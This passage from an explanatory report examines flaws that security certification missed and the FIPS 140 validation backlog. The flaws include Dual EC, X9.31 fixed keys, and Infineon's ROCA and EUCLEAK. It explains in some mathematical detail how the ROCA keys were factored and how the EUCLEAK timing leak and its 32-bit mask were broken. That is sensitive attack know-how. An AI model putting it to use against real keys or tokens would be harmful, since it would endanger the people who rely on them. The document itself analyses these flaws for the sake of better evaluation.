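
This excuses the laboratories for Dual EC, but not the scheme as a whole, because NIST wrote the standard and also helps run the validation programme. NIST knew of the problem by 2007 and could have replaced the default points or dropped the generator. The laboratories share some of the blame for X9.31. They had the security policies, and Cohney and colleagues argue that they should have recognised a weakness published in 1998. They could at least have asked the certifier whether a fixed key was acceptable.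 A flawed standard does not excuse the laboratory at all for ScreenOS, where it failed to notice that the approved generator was not in use.

An approved list also spreads mistakes. Until 2007 NIST approved only two generators for FIPS 140, so a vendor that wanted a certificate had little choice. NIST began to phase out X9.31 in 2011 but did not remove it from the list until January 2016. X9.31 accounted for 47 percent of the certificates issued for random number generators between 2008 and 2016. Cohney and colleagues suspect that NIST saw little point in correcting a specification it was about to retire, while vendors went on implementing it as written. The cost of a new certificate may also have discouraged vendors from replacing X9.31.

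Publishing the standard let outsiders find the back door. Shumow and Ferguson needed only the document; if the design had been secret, they would have had to take a product apart. The main failure came afterwards, when NIST left the generator in the standard despite a public explanation of how to exploit it.

### Reviewing standards and testing entropy

NIST reopened its standard for random number generators to public comment in September 2013, which led to the removal of Dual EC. Kelsey, who had joined NIST by then, presented the history of the affair to one of its advisory committees in May 2014. Cohney and colleagues consider the three remaining generators sounder in theory and practice, but they warn that one of the three, CTR_DRBG, could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack as X9.31 if a vendor failed to update the generator's key.

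By 2018 NIST was also moving towards automated module testing and planned to make vendors fully responsible for the security of their products. Automation could reduce the influence of a laboratory's workload or commercial interests, but it would not necessarily reveal a fixed key, because a known-answer test supplies its own key instead of the one the product normally uses.

A separate assessment covers the physical source of the seed. NIST's SP 800-90B sets out how to measure the source's entropy, or unpredictability, as min-entropy. If the most likely value has probability p, the min-entropy is −log₂ p bits. A fair coin gives one bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads three quarters of the time gives about 0.4. American protection profiles for Common Criteria require this assessment too. According to Patel, the vendor must explain where the randomness physically comes from, describe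 the tests that detect a failing source, and estimate the min-entropy from the source's raw output.

Bad sources of randomness do occur. In 2013 researchers recovered 184 private keys from a sample of about two million that smart cards had generated for Taiwan's citizen identity system. They suspected that some of the cards had faulty hardware generators and failed to process the raw output properly.

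Patel found that vendors often struggle to provide the evidence. The entropy source may be inside a licensed chip whose supplier will not document it, and the product's software may offer no way to read the raw output. The analysis can also require more data than the device can store, so evaluators write scripts to move the data off in pieces.

Even a thorough entropy assessment would have missed the failures in this section, because they all occurred after the generator was seeded. Anyone who knows d can predict Dual EC's output, however good the seed. The fixed key in FortiOS let an attacker calculate the state of X9.31 from its output. Yubico's self-test put predictable data in a buffer that a working generator was supposed to fill.

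## Infineon chips from ROCA to EUCLEAK: flaws that high-level evaluations missed

Entropy tests would also have missed a flaw in chips from Infineon, a German company and one of the three largest makers of security chips. The chips had a sound random number generator, but a library on them turned its output into RSA keys that outsiders could break. Researchers published this flaw, known as ROCA, in 2017. In 2024 they published EUCLEAK, a flaw in the company's code for elliptic-curve signatures. Both flaws were inside the evaluated product, and commercial laboratories missed them in the most demanding evaluations they perform.

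### Why chips get the deepest evaluations

A smart-card chip is a small computer that holds secret keys in a bank card, a passport or a login token. An attacker may have stolen the card or may even be its owner, so the chip has to protect its keys from someone who can cut it open, disturb its power supply or record the faint radio signals it gives off while calculating. Recalling chips with a faulty design can mean replacing millions of identity documents.

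For these reasons, makers usually have such chips evaluated at EAL5 or above, with a vulnerability analysis at AVA_VAN.5, the highest of five grades. A product at this grade must resist attackers with high attack potential, whereas the American profiles described earlier require resistance only to attackers with basic attack potential.

European certifiers and laboratories share a points system for rating attacks on smart cards. The evaluator gives each attack one score for identification, the work of devising it and making it succeed once, and another for exploitation, the work of repeating it on another card with instructions.

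| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time, from under an hour to over a month | 0 to 5 | 0 to 8 |
| Expertise, from layman to several kinds of expert | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the design, from public to closely guarded | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |
| Number of chips needed | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 |
| Equipment, from none to several custom-built tools | 0 to 7 | 0 to 8 |
| Access to test chips with protections switched off | 0 to 6 | Not scored |

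A total of 31 or more counts as high. The chip fails AVA_VAN.5 if the laboratory finds a working attack that scores below 31. It can pass even if the laboratory knows how to break it, provided the attack is difficult enough.

Chip evaluations are also the basis for the composite certificates mentioned earlier. The chip maker has the chip certified, often together with a cryptographic library. A card maker then adds an operating system and an application, and its laboratory relies on the chip's certificate instead of repeating the tests. This is sensible because it saves a great deal of work and few card makers could examine a chip themselves, but a flaw in the library passes into every product built on it.

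### How ROCA's primes gave the key away

An RSA key is built from two large secret prime numbers, p and q. Their product N is public, and anyone who can factor N into p and q can forge the owner's signatures. In a 2048-bit key, each prime has 1024 bits. Software usually finds each prime by picking random numbers until one is prime, which is slow on a smart card.

Infineon's library took a shortcut. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that all its primes had the form

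p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

Here k and a are random, and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. M is fixed, and for a 2048-bit key it is the product of the first 126 primes. Since 65537 is a prime that does not divide M, none of those 126 primes can divide p. The card therefore wastes no time on candidates with small factors. The researchers thought speed was the most likely reason for the design.

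The drawback is that M, at 971 bits, is almost as long as p, which leaves about 53 bits for k. The powers of 65537 have only about 2^256 different remainders modulo M, so the two random choices together give p roughly 309 bits of unpredictability instead of nearly 1,024. The known structure allows a better attack than searching all 2^309 possibilities, which would be infeasible.

In 1996 the cryptographer Don Coppersmith published a method for factoring N when half the bits of p are known. A variant works if the attacker knows the remainder of p after division by a large enough number, which must be longer than 512 bits for a 2048-bit key. An attacker could therefore guess the value of a, calculate the remainder modulo M, and use the variant to find k, but this would still take about 2^255 guesses.

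But M is much longer than the required 512 bits, so Nemec and colleagues could leave out some of its prime factors. The prime p still has the same form with the smaller number M′, but there are fewer remainders to try. For example, if M is 2·3·5·7 = 210, the powers of 65537 leave 12 different remainders. Without the 7, M′ is 30 and only four are left. The researchers chose which factors to drop and reduced M′ to 553 bits and the number of guesses for a 2048-bit key to 2^34.3, or about 21 billion. Each guess took about a fifth of a second.

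| Key length | Worst case on one processor core | Worst-case cost on rented Amazon computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.93 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 bits | 2.84 × 10^25 years | Not practical |
| 4096 bits | 1.28 × 10^9 years | Not practical |

On average, the attack takes half the worst-case time and money, so breaking a 2048-bit key would cost about $20,000. The work is easy to split among many computers, so an attacker would not have to wait decades. A 3072-bit key is safer than a 4096-bit one because the library used the same M for 3072 bits as for 2048, which made a smaller share of each prime predictable.

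Nemec and colleagues extrapolated the figure for 2048-bit keys. They factored random keys of 512 and 1024 bits, but for 2048 bits they generated 137,000 keys on an affected card and picked 24 that they knew would need few guesses. They factored each of these within a week, and the times matched their estimate.

The researchers had seen neither the source code nor the compiled code, and worked only from keys the cards had generated. An earlier study had found that when these keys were divided by small primes, the remainders were unevenly distributed. For example, dividing an ordinary large prime by 11 can leave any remainder from 1 to 10, but dividing an Infineon prime by 11 could leave only 1 or 10.

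N has the same regularity, so anyone can recognise an affected public key in microseconds. The researchers found no false alarms among a million keys from another library. They released the test so that users could check their own keys, though attackers can also use it to choose targets.

### The certificates and Estonia's identity cards

The flawed library was in use by 2012 at the latest. Devices containing it had FIPS 140-2 certificates and Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+, and EMVCo, the payment-card standards body, had approved it for bank cards. Nemec and colleagues found no affected keys on the 13 bank cards they collected, but they found them in 10 of 41 laptops. Those 10 had Infineon Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), chips that protect a computer's keys. The researchers estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

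Estonia could measure the problem better than most countries because it had a public directory of citizens' keys. Estonians use their identity cards to log in to government services, sign documents and vote online. About 55 percent of a random sample of 130,152 citizens had vulnerable keys. So did all 4,414 e-residents (foreigners with an Estonian digital identity) in another sample. Keys for the separate mobile-phone service were unaffected.

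The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in early February 2017. According to *sec-certs*, large customers were supposed to learn of it from card vendors or confidential notices between European governments, but Estonia did not find out until early September, shortly before municipal elections with online voting. The flaw was announced publicly in mid-October. In early November, Estonia suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards until their holders updated them to use elliptic-curve keys instead of RSA.

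At $20,000 a key, forging the signatures of all 760,000 Estonian cardholders would have cost about $15 billion, so an attack on the whole electorate was not realistic. But $20,000 would be a modest sum to forge one company director's signature on a large contract, and the attacker would not need to touch the card.

Estonia was fortunate that its cards could switch to another algorithm, because the library was often in read-only memory and could not be changed after delivery. Nemec and colleagues suggested that owners of such devices generate their keys elsewhere and import them, or use a less affected key length such as 3072 bits. Importing keys loses part of the benefit of a secure chip, since the key exists for a time on an ordinary computer.

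### Following references between certificates

A composite certificate normally refers to the certificates of its components, so a government that learns of a faulty chip can in principle follow these references to every product that contains it. *sec-certs* tested this idea on the notice about ROCA that an Austrian health-service provider sent to European governments on 20 June 2017.

The notice mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library but named only two smart-card products and the firm that had put them together, not Infineon. The products' certificates referred to the certificates of two versions of an Infineon chip, whose full titles included version 1.02.013 of the RSA library. More than a hundred other certificates also referred to these two versions. The certificate for Estonia's card did not, because the card contained a different Infineon chip with the same library.

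Someone who realised that the fault was in the library could have looked up all the chips that contained it and found the Estonian card. The notice contained hints, but it took an expert to see which component mattered. The entry in the public vulnerability database was also misleading at first, because it gave the library's version but listed only TPMs and laptops, although most of Infineon's smart cards were affected too.

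Using that entry, the project's software linked 16 certificates to the flaw directly and another 119 by reference. A text search of the international portal for the library's version number found 32 certificates. The comparison favors the software because its developers already knew what they were looking for. One certificate may also refer to another because one product replaced the other or because both were evaluated at the same time, so some of the 119 may cover products that didn't contain the library.

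Certification reports also help attackers find related products. Researchers who extracted a key from Google's Titan login token in 2021 found its chip hard to study directly. They used German and Dutch certification reports to find similar chips in smart cards they could program themselves, and developed their attack on one of those cards.

### EUCLEAK

Infineon's other flaw affected ECDSA, the signature method that had also suffered from Yubico's self-test. For every signature, the chip picks a secret number k and calculates its inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k modulo a fixed prime n. If h stands for a hash of the message, d for the private key and r for a number that forms part of the signature, the other part of the signature is

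s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

The values s, r and h are public or easy to obtain, so anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve the equation for d.

Infineon calculated the inverse with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which repeatedly divides one number by another and keeps the remainder. The time this takes depends on the numbers. Inverting 50 modulo 101 takes two divisions, while inverting 62 takes seven. A chip can hide these differences by performing the same number of operations in the same time for every input, but Infineon's did not.

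As a defence, the library first multiplied k by a random 32-bit mask, so that the chip inverted the product instead of k itself. Roche reports in *EUCLEAK* that the timing still revealed enough to work out the product. A 32-bit mask has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can try them all, derive k from each, and check the result against the signature.

Roche, of the French security firm NinjaLab, measured the timing by holding a small probe close to the chip and recording its electromagnetic emissions. He first studied the library on a programmable smart card with a similar Infineon chip, then attacked a YubiKey 5, a widely used login token. The equipment cost around $11,000. An attacker would have to take the token, open its casing, record the emissions for a few minutes, close the casing and return the token before the owner noticed. The analysis took about a day. With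 the resulting copy of the private key, the attacker can log in as the owner for as long as the website accepts the token. The attacker may also need the owner's user name, password or PIN, according to heise's *Yubikey cloning attack*.

Roche wrote that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. His count covers evaluations from 2010 to 2024 of Infineon chips with the vulnerable code. Most were at AVA_VAN.5, but those of TPMs were at AVA_VAN.4, one grade lower. There were also nearly 30 procedures to extend existing certificates.

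The 80 evaluations were not independent searches of the code, because the chips belonged to a few related families and a laboratory can reuse earlier results for parts that have not changed. *sec-certs* also notes that the same laboratory usually re-evaluates a product, because confidentiality makes it hard for another to repeat the work. Still, each new evaluation gave the laboratory another opportunity to examine the code.

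### TPM-Fail and Minerva

Two flaws published in 2019 were easier to exploit because they did not require a probe. TPM-Fail affected a TPM from STMicroelectronics that was certified under FIPS 140-2 and under Common Criteria at EAL4+. The chip signed slightly faster when k began with zeros, and an attacker who timed about 40,000 signatures could calculate the private key from the fast ones. With an Intel TPM implemented in the processor's firmware, an attacker with administrator rights needed only about 1,300 signatures. The researchers also recovered the key of a VPN server that used the Intel TPM by timing 45,000 connections over a network. They had identified one certificate for the STMicroelectronics chip, but *sec-certs* found six that matched the vulnerable firmware versions.

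Minerva was a similar leak in five software libraries and a smart card, the Athena IDProtect, which also had certificates under both schemes. About 2,100 signatures were enough to recover the card's key. *Analyzing the security certifications landscape* (Jančár, Švenda and colleagues, 2022) described how hard it was to report the flaw. Athena no longer existed, and its buyer, the chip company NXP, could not notify every user because it did not know who they all were. NXP traced the leak to a library from the chip maker Atmel but gave no details. The researchers learned more from the library's security target, which described a secure set of elliptic-curve functions and a fast set with no protection against attacks that measure power consumption. The card had probably used the fast set by mistake.

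### Physical access, cost and secrecy

Infineon responded to ROCA by saying that it had adopted its method of generating primes around 2010 after thorough reviews, that the German certifier had certified the function containing it, and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. This may all be true, but it is better evidence that the reviews were limited than that the method was good. The company developed new versions of the library and updates for TPMs, but many cards in use could not receive them.

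An attacker needs the device to exploit EUCLEAK. That is a poor defence of the certificate, because AVA_VAN.5 exists for attackers who have the chip and good laboratory equipment. It does limit the risk to most YubiKey owners, since someone who steals passwords over the internet cannot use the attack. For them, the official severity score of medium, 4.9 out of 10 according to heise, is fair. Roche himself advised people to keep using their tokens because logging in without one is riskier.

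A laboratory that had found EUCLEAK should have failed the chip, even though a chip can pass under the scoring system if the known attacks are difficult enough. An attack must score at least 31 for the chip to pass, and on the published scale EUCLEAK scores roughly 24. Identification earns 5 points for more than a month of work, 5 for an expert and 3 for specialised equipment. Exploitation earns 3 points for less than a day, 4 for an expert and 4 for equipment. A laboratory might score some factors differently, but even if the attack took several kinds of expert, the total would be 28.

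Infineon had a corrected library when Roche published his results, but as far as he knew, it had not yet passed a new Common Criteria evaluation. Yubico had already replaced Infineon's code with its own in firmware version 5.7, which owners of older tokens cannot install. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, reports that his employer, the security consultancy NCC Group, received a request to reproduce the attack in late 2024.

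Secrecy probably delayed both discoveries. Researchers had to infer Infineon's methods from keys and radio signals, which takes far longer than reading code. It also kept away cryptographers who might have warned the company. In 2006 Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier published a similar way of generating primes on smart cards, but with a randomly chosen number where Infineon always used 65537. Nemec and colleagues found that the published version did not have the flaw.

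The laboratories and certifiers have publicly explained much less. Outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluator examined the key generator and judged it safe, or never examined it. *sec-certs* found that certifiers also do not explain why a certificate ends early. It recommended that they publish the reason so that customers can tell a routine expiry from an unfixable flaw.

### The laboratory, the method or the state of knowledge

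An evaluator cannot be expected to find an attack that depends on undiscovered mathematics. Of the attacks in this section, ROCA comes closest to being one. Coppersmith's method was public, but before 2017 researchers had used it against real RSA keys only once, on the Taiwanese identity cards mentioned earlier. Nobody had yet published how to shrink M.

The laboratory could have caught the problem without working out the whole attack, by noticing that the primes were far from random and asking Infineon to prove that this was safe. The remainders from dividing a few hundred of the primes by 11 would have been enough to show the pattern. That test is easy to propose with hindsight, and the evaluation method did not prescribe it. Laboratories tested the random number generator and checked that the keys functioned, and found no fault in either. Nemec and colleagues also wrote that Infineon supplied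 the library only as compiled code, even for certification, which would have concealed the formula. Roche says that laboratories do see the source code. Both may be right, if the chip's laboratory had the source and the laboratories for later composite products did not. In that case only one group of evaluators was in a good position to question the design, and everyone else relied on that group.

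The state of knowledge is a weak excuse for missing EUCLEAK. Paul Kocher had described timing attacks on cryptography in 1996, and a variable-time inversion is an obvious place to look for one. The laboratories had suitable equipment and better access than Roche. The mask may have reassured them, since it looks like a reasonable countermeasure until someone calculates how little a 32-bit mask hides. Once it had passed one evaluation, later evaluators had little reason to re-examine it. The evaluation method was therefore partly at fault, because it encouraged laboratories to reuse old results but did not require a fresh team to attack old code from time to time.

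The laboratories have the least excuse for missing TPM-Fail, which they could have found by timing a large number of signatures and checking whether the times varied with the secret. For Minerva, the composite method had provided the right warning, because the library's security target stated which functions lacked protection. The card's developer and laboratory only had to check whether the card called any of those functions.

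These flaws do not prove that high-level evaluations are useless, because the public rarely hears about the flaws that evaluations catch. A laboratory reports those confidentially and the vendor repairs them, so published research mostly covers the ones that laboratories missed. Roche's success also took a long search by a specialist who could choose his target, whereas a laboratory works to a contract and has to cover the whole chip.

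*sec-certs* recommended that laboratories automate more of their tests and publish the steps, so that others could repeat them. Automating the tests of key generation would take little effort, and the detection tool for ROCA already automates part of it. Nemec and colleagues suggested a more ambitious remedy, in which two or more independent implementations generate each key together, so that a mistake in one does not expose the key. This would make customers less dependent on any single vendor or laboratory, but it would require changes to existing protocols, and some known methods are too slow for a smart card.

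## The FIPS 140 queue, 2020 to 2026

Delays like the one that held up Infineon's corrected library have long been a problem under FIPS 140, where every laboratory sends its reports to the same small certifier, the CMVP. The CMVP's review is the main check on the laboratories, but it has also taken up most of the validation time for many modules.

### Where a module waits

The CMVP starts its work after the laboratory finishes testing. The stages below come from NIST's *Modules In Process*, and the counts come from the list that NIST (2026) updated on 30 November 2026.

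| Stage | Who has to act | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| Cost Recovery | NIST's billing office and the laboratory | 3 |
| Pending Resubmission | Laboratory, after a quick first check | 13 |
| Pending Review | CMVP | 13 |
| Review | CMVP | 69 |
| Comment Resolution – Lab | Laboratory | 52 |
| Comment Resolution – CMVP | CMVP | 19 |
| Finalization | CMVP and laboratory | 3 |

Another nine modules were in process but not named, because vendors and laboratories can choose to stay off the list. Of the 172 named, 101 were waiting for the CMVP and 65 for the laboratory, so the government is not responsible for all of the delay. One set of Cisco routers had been back with its laboratory since January.

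Modules can also spend a long time at the laboratory before the CMVP reviews them. On 28 November 2026, a separate list from NIST (2026) showed 226 modules at this earlier stage. Microsoft's main cryptographic library for Windows 11 version 24H2 had been at that stage for more than 19 months. The list does not show whether the vendor or the laboratory is responsible for the delay.

### The change of standard

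The backlog grew while NIST was replacing FIPS 140-2 with FIPS 140-3, which the US Secretary of Commerce approved in March 2019. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the new standard made few major technical changes, but it took its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, so NIST had to change many of its procedures.

The CMVP began accepting FIPS 140-3 submissions on 22 September 2020. A year later it stopped accepting new modules under FIPS 140-2, except from vendors with an extension, who had until the end of March 2022. NIST had warned that the queue was growing because its limited staff also had to prepare the new process, and it expected this to continue well into 2021. In a June 2022 notice, NIST (2022) still acknowledged "a significant backlog" and encouraged agencies to use modules that already had certificates.

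The first FIPS 140-3 certificates appeared after September 2022, judging by the order of news items from the laboratory atsec. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that only 19 modules had completed validation in early 2024, more than three years after submissions opened.

### Two-year certificates with less review

As a remedy, NIST introduced a temporary certificate called an interim validation on 6 June 2024. SafeLogic's *NIST Announces Availability of FIPS 140-3 Interim Validation Option*, a notice from a company that sells cryptographic modules, sets out the terms. The CMVP had to have received the module before 1 January 2024. An accredited laboratory had to have fully tested the module and recommended it for validation, and had to complete and sign a CMVP checklist.

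The CMVP then checked the submission for completeness instead of giving it a full review. The resulting certificate lasted two years instead of five and carried the words "Interim Validation". The laboratory atsec told vendors in *Final call to submit for interim validation* that these certificates offered "reduced assurance" because the review was less rigorous.

This was a reasonable emergency measure, since all the modules had been through full laboratory testing. But the government now relied more heavily on the findings of laboratories that the vendors had paid. Buyers could at least see from a module's certificate whether it had received the lighter review.

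It is unclear how much the measure helped. In late 2024 atsec described the queue as much improved and expected normal reviews to resume in 2025. A year later Jason Lawlor of Lightship Security, which carried out the American evaluation of FortiOS, told developers in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025) that the temporary certificates had not significantly shortened the process. Both accounts could be right if the interim scheme cleared old submissions but did little for vendors who submitted later.

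The scheme also postponed some of the work. The earliest interim certificates were due to expire in June 2026, a few months before the last FIPS 140-2 certificates. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, wrote in *NIST CMVP Interim Validation & Jammy FIPS* that it planned to get its two-year certificates for version 22.04 extended to five years by rewriting a document in a new format. Five entries for Ubuntu 22.04 were in comment resolution in November 2026, though NIST's list does not show whether entries are extensions or new submissions.

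### Fifteen people and a shutdown

Lawlor estimated that the CMVP had about 15 people in October 2025 to deal with 23 laboratories. He described it as "Growing program – shrinking resources". A typical level 1 module took about a year to validate, of which testing took only two to four months.

That month the US government partly shut down. According to Lawlor, the CMVP's reviewers counted as essential and kept working, but the administrative staff who handled matters such as fees did not. New submissions could therefore be delayed until their fees cleared.

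The CMVP told laboratories that it would shorten the queue by doing focused reviews of some modules, such as level 1 software. It aimed to cut the wait to six months by the end of 2025 and clear the queue by mid-2026.

Some vendors also had to wait before they could submit a module. From 2026 almost every new module needed a built-in source of randomness with its own certificate, and the queue for those certificates had grown to as much as three months, according to Geomys, a company that had the cryptographic module of the programming language Go validated. In its *Go and FIPS 140 November update* (2025), Geomys expected to submit the next version of the module in January. In February it was still waiting. NIST had sent comments on the entropy source, and the laboratory had apparently never asked Geomys for data that NIST might now require. Geomys complained in its *Go and FIPS 140 February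 update* (2026) that the test procedures in question did not seem to be public. The module joined the CMVP's list on 22 April.

### Would the queue have taken 67 months to clear?

Lawlor's slides give two figures that look alarming together. On 24 September 2025 there were 236 modules in process, and the CMVP had issued seven certificates in August and September. At 3.5 certificates a month, clearing the list would take

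236 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 67 months,

which is longer than the five years a normal certificate lasts. The last vendor on the list would have received its certificate in spring 2031.

That did not happen, because the two months were exceptional. NIST numbers its certificates in sequence, so the numbers show roughly how many it has issued. It issued number 4979 at the end of February 2025, according to its monthly *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2025), and had reached 5050 by the end of July and 5114 by 19 December. On 4 June 2026, Yubico (2026) announced that one of its products had received number 5302.

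| Period | Certificates | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| March to July 2025 | 71 | 14 |
| August and September 2025 | 7 | 3.5 |
| October to December 2025 | 57 | 19 |
| January 2026 | 37 | 37 |
| February to early June 2026 | 151 | about 37 |

In just over eight months after September, the CMVP issued about 245 certificates, more than the number of modules that had been on the list. But new modules kept arriving, so the list still held 244 on 24 July 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). Sec-certs recorded 217 on 10 August, and by the end of November the number had fallen to 181.

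A vendor cares more about when it will get its own certificate than about when the list will be empty. If modules arrive about as fast as they leave, the average time in the queue is the number of modules divided by the number that leave each month. With 236 modules and about 30 certificates a month, that is just under eight months. Daily records from sec-certs allow a rough check against three modules that were already on the list in September 2025.

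| Module | Days waiting for a reviewer | Days under review | Days with laboratory for comments | Days with CMVP for answers | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, version 1.0.0 | 200 | 116 | 15 | 13 | 344 |
| Amazon Nitro security engine | 329 | 25 | 9 | 14 | 377 |
| Intel network controller | 250 | 50 | 40 | 1 | 341 |

The figures come from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the Go module and its similar pages for the Amazon and Intel modules. They are approximate because the records are missing some days. All three modules left the list or reached the final stage between late April and early June 2026, seven to eight and a half months after Lawlor's count. Three modules are a small sample, but the estimate of eight months was much closer than the estimate of 67 months.

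The simple division also treats all the modules on the list as a single line. In November 2025 Geomys counted fewer than 40 modules ahead of its own, since many of the others were behind it or already under review. A module can also leave the list without a certificate. NIST's *2016-2014 Notices* announced that the CMVP would drop modules that had not completed validation within two years, and that their vendors would have to submit them again and pay a new fee.

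But the number of certificates overstates how much work the reviewers did. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026) lists 12 certificates that the CMVP issued to 12 companies on 13 January 2026, eight of them for modules with "Java" in their names. Most were probably the same module under different brands. A company can buy the right to put its own name on a validated module instead of developing one, which leaves the CMVP little new to examine. Some of the surge in early 2026 therefore reflects rebranding rather than faster reviews.

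The CMVP missed its target of having no queue by mid-2026, but waits for a reviewer did get shorter. Version 1.0.0 of the Go module had waited at least 200 days, while its successor waited 82, from late April to mid-July 2026. In November, nine of the 13 modules awaiting review had waited about a month or less. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025 for reasons not shown on the list.

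Part of the wait may have moved to the next stage. One of the 69 modules under review in November had been there since July. Earlier in the year, Geomys's laboratory had told Geomys that a module could be officially in review for some time before any comments arrived.

### The end of FIPS 140-2 certificates

The queue mattered more as September 2026 approached. Until September 21, American and Canadian agencies could use modules with FIPS 140-2 certificates in new systems. Under the schedule in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, the CMVP would then move these certificates to a historical list, and agencies could use the modules only in existing systems. Every module on the November list was listed for validation under FIPS 140-3.

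Agencies may not use a module whose certificate has been revoked, but they did not have to switch off old equipment when a certificate became historical. NIST advised them to keep using FIPS 140-2 modules until replacements were available. However, a vendor whose new module was still in the queue could not offer the old one for a new system. This gave vendors a strong incentive to submit before the deadline, which may help explain why the list was longer in July 2026 than the previous September.

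Federal agencies have little room to make exceptions. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected plain text. This makes the rule simple to enforce, but it doesn't account for the quality of the encryption, so a well-tested library awaiting review counts the same as an untested one.

### Security fixes and certified versions

A vendor may claim FIPS 140 compliance only while its product uses the validated version of the module. If the vendor fixes a flaw in the module, the new version has no certificate. The customer can install the fix and lose certified status, or keep the certified version with its known flaw. Yubico faced this problem in 2019, when the corrected firmware for its FIPS keys had to be certified again.

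The Go module shows how long a certified version can lag behind the current one. Version 1.0.0 received certificate number 5247 in spring 2026, according to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026). Version 1.26.0 had already been part of the Go language for more than two months, and it was still in comment resolution at the end of October. Geomys describes new features in the later version, not a security fix, so the delay did not force anyone to run software with a known flaw. However, a version with an important fix would have waited just as long unless the CMVP had handled it faster.

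Apple had a similar overlap. On 30 November 2026, the modules for its version 26 operating systems were still with the CMVP, while those for version 27 had been with a laboratory for more than a month. A company that releases a new system every year can easily receive a certificate after the next version is out.

Geomys reduced the problem by keeping the module separate from the rest of Go. Programmers can install the latest release of Go and configure it to use the certified module, so flaws elsewhere in Go can be repaired at once. The encrypted USB drives showed the danger of a narrow boundary, but here it helps, because fewer repairs affect a certificate that covers less code.

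NIST has procedures for updating a validated module that are easier than a full new validation. The *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) has separate rules for changes that do not affect security, though these changes still require a minimum of testing. NIST also has a procedure for repairing published vulnerabilities. Lawlor advises vendors to disclose any vulnerabilities that affect their module, explain how they are handling them, and plan for such repairs over the certificate's five years. These procedures reduce testing, but the certificate does not cover the repaired version until the CMVP has accepted it.

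Older modules were in a worse position. By October 2025, according to Lawlor, vendors could no longer submit updates to FIPS 140-2 certificates. For almost a year before the deadline, a vendor that found a flaw in such a module could not repair it and keep the certificate. It had to join the main queue for a FIPS 140-3 certificate instead.

Common Criteria handles updates through a procedure called assurance continuity. The developer writes an analysis of each change and its effect on the evidence for the original certificate. If the certifier agrees that the changes are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version, normally without another laboratory evaluation. A major change requires a re-evaluation, in which the laboratory can reuse earlier results for unchanged parts.

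This is quicker for small changes, but it relies on the developer's own account of them. Changing one line of code can greatly affect security, so the certifier has to judge a change's consequences, not just its size. Extending a certificate for a minor change also involves no new search for vulnerabilities. Certifiers handled nearly 30 extensions for Infineon chips that contained the flaw behind EUCLEAK. Neither scheme removes the dilemma, though Europe's new scheme has added specific rules for patches.

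### What NIST can automate

NIST has already automated the algorithm tests, which are repetitive and have definite results. The algorithm certificate for version 1.26.0 of the Go module has 3,366 rows, because it covers many algorithms on many combinations of operating system and processor. A human reviewer would be slow to check every row and likely to miss an error.

NIST has also changed the format of the documents that laboratories submit, so that software can process more of the information. According to atsec's *First SP800-140Br1 Compliant FIPS 140-3 Certificates*, the first three modules to use the new format received certificates in July 2024. atsec had submitted its first trial module the previous September. NIST expects automatic processing of these files to reduce the backlog.

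A larger project, the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program, would extend this to the testing and review of whole modules. Lawlor lists its aims as automatic rule checks, electronic submission of test evidence and faster handling of comments. Vendors could eventually connect it to their software build systems and repeat the tests whenever the code changes. That could shorten the wait for security fixes in particular, because the vendor would have fresh evidence for each new version.

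The project was still a pilot in October 2025. A demonstration server had been running since that spring, according to atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026*. Before the industry's conference in April 2026, NIST published its final status report for September 2024 and a draft of the one for April 2025. The conference programme included a talk on deploying the system, so NIST was still planning its introduction.

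Software can check that a submission is complete, that its tables agree with each other, and that each algorithm has a certificate for the right processor and key size. It could catch errors like Patel's examples of algorithm certificates that do not match the product. Software has more trouble judging whether the module's boundary makes sense or whether a vendor's explanation of its entropy source is convincing. NIST's comments on the Go module's entropy source were about the vendor's justification for one of its settings, which a format check would not have settled.

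Automation also depends on what evidence the laboratory must supply. A program that checked only known answers could have missed the unused generator in Juniper's ScreenOS, as the laboratory did. An experienced reviewer might have asked which code produced the final output, but nobody did.

### Is the review worth the wait?

A laboratory that expects reviewers to question its report has a reason to do the work properly, even though the vendor is paying. The CMVP sent comments on all three modules in the table of waiting times, and 71 modules were in a comment stage in November 2026. The comments are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many concern security problems rather than badly written documents.

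Review also missed the fixed keys and the unused generator described earlier. This weakens the case for making every vendor wait most of a year, especially when agencies keep using older modules in the meantime. It doesn't justify abolishing review, which may have caught other faults and discouraged careless testing. The delay was shorter than the two to three years common under the Orange Book, but software vendors now release new versions far more often.

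NIST could use the interim certificates to measure what full review adds, by comparing flaws discovered in modules that had only the completeness check with flaws in similar modules that had a full review. The comparison would be imperfect because vendors chose whether to take part, and NIST would have to allow for each module's type and age. If the results were similar, NIST would have good grounds for shorter reviews.

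In the meantime, focused reviews are a sensible compromise if the CMVP chooses the modules well. A rebranded copy of a validated library needs little attention, but a new hardware design or an unusual entropy source needs a lot. Treating all level 1 software as low risk would be harder to defend, because a level 1 library may protect far more data than a tamper-resistant device.

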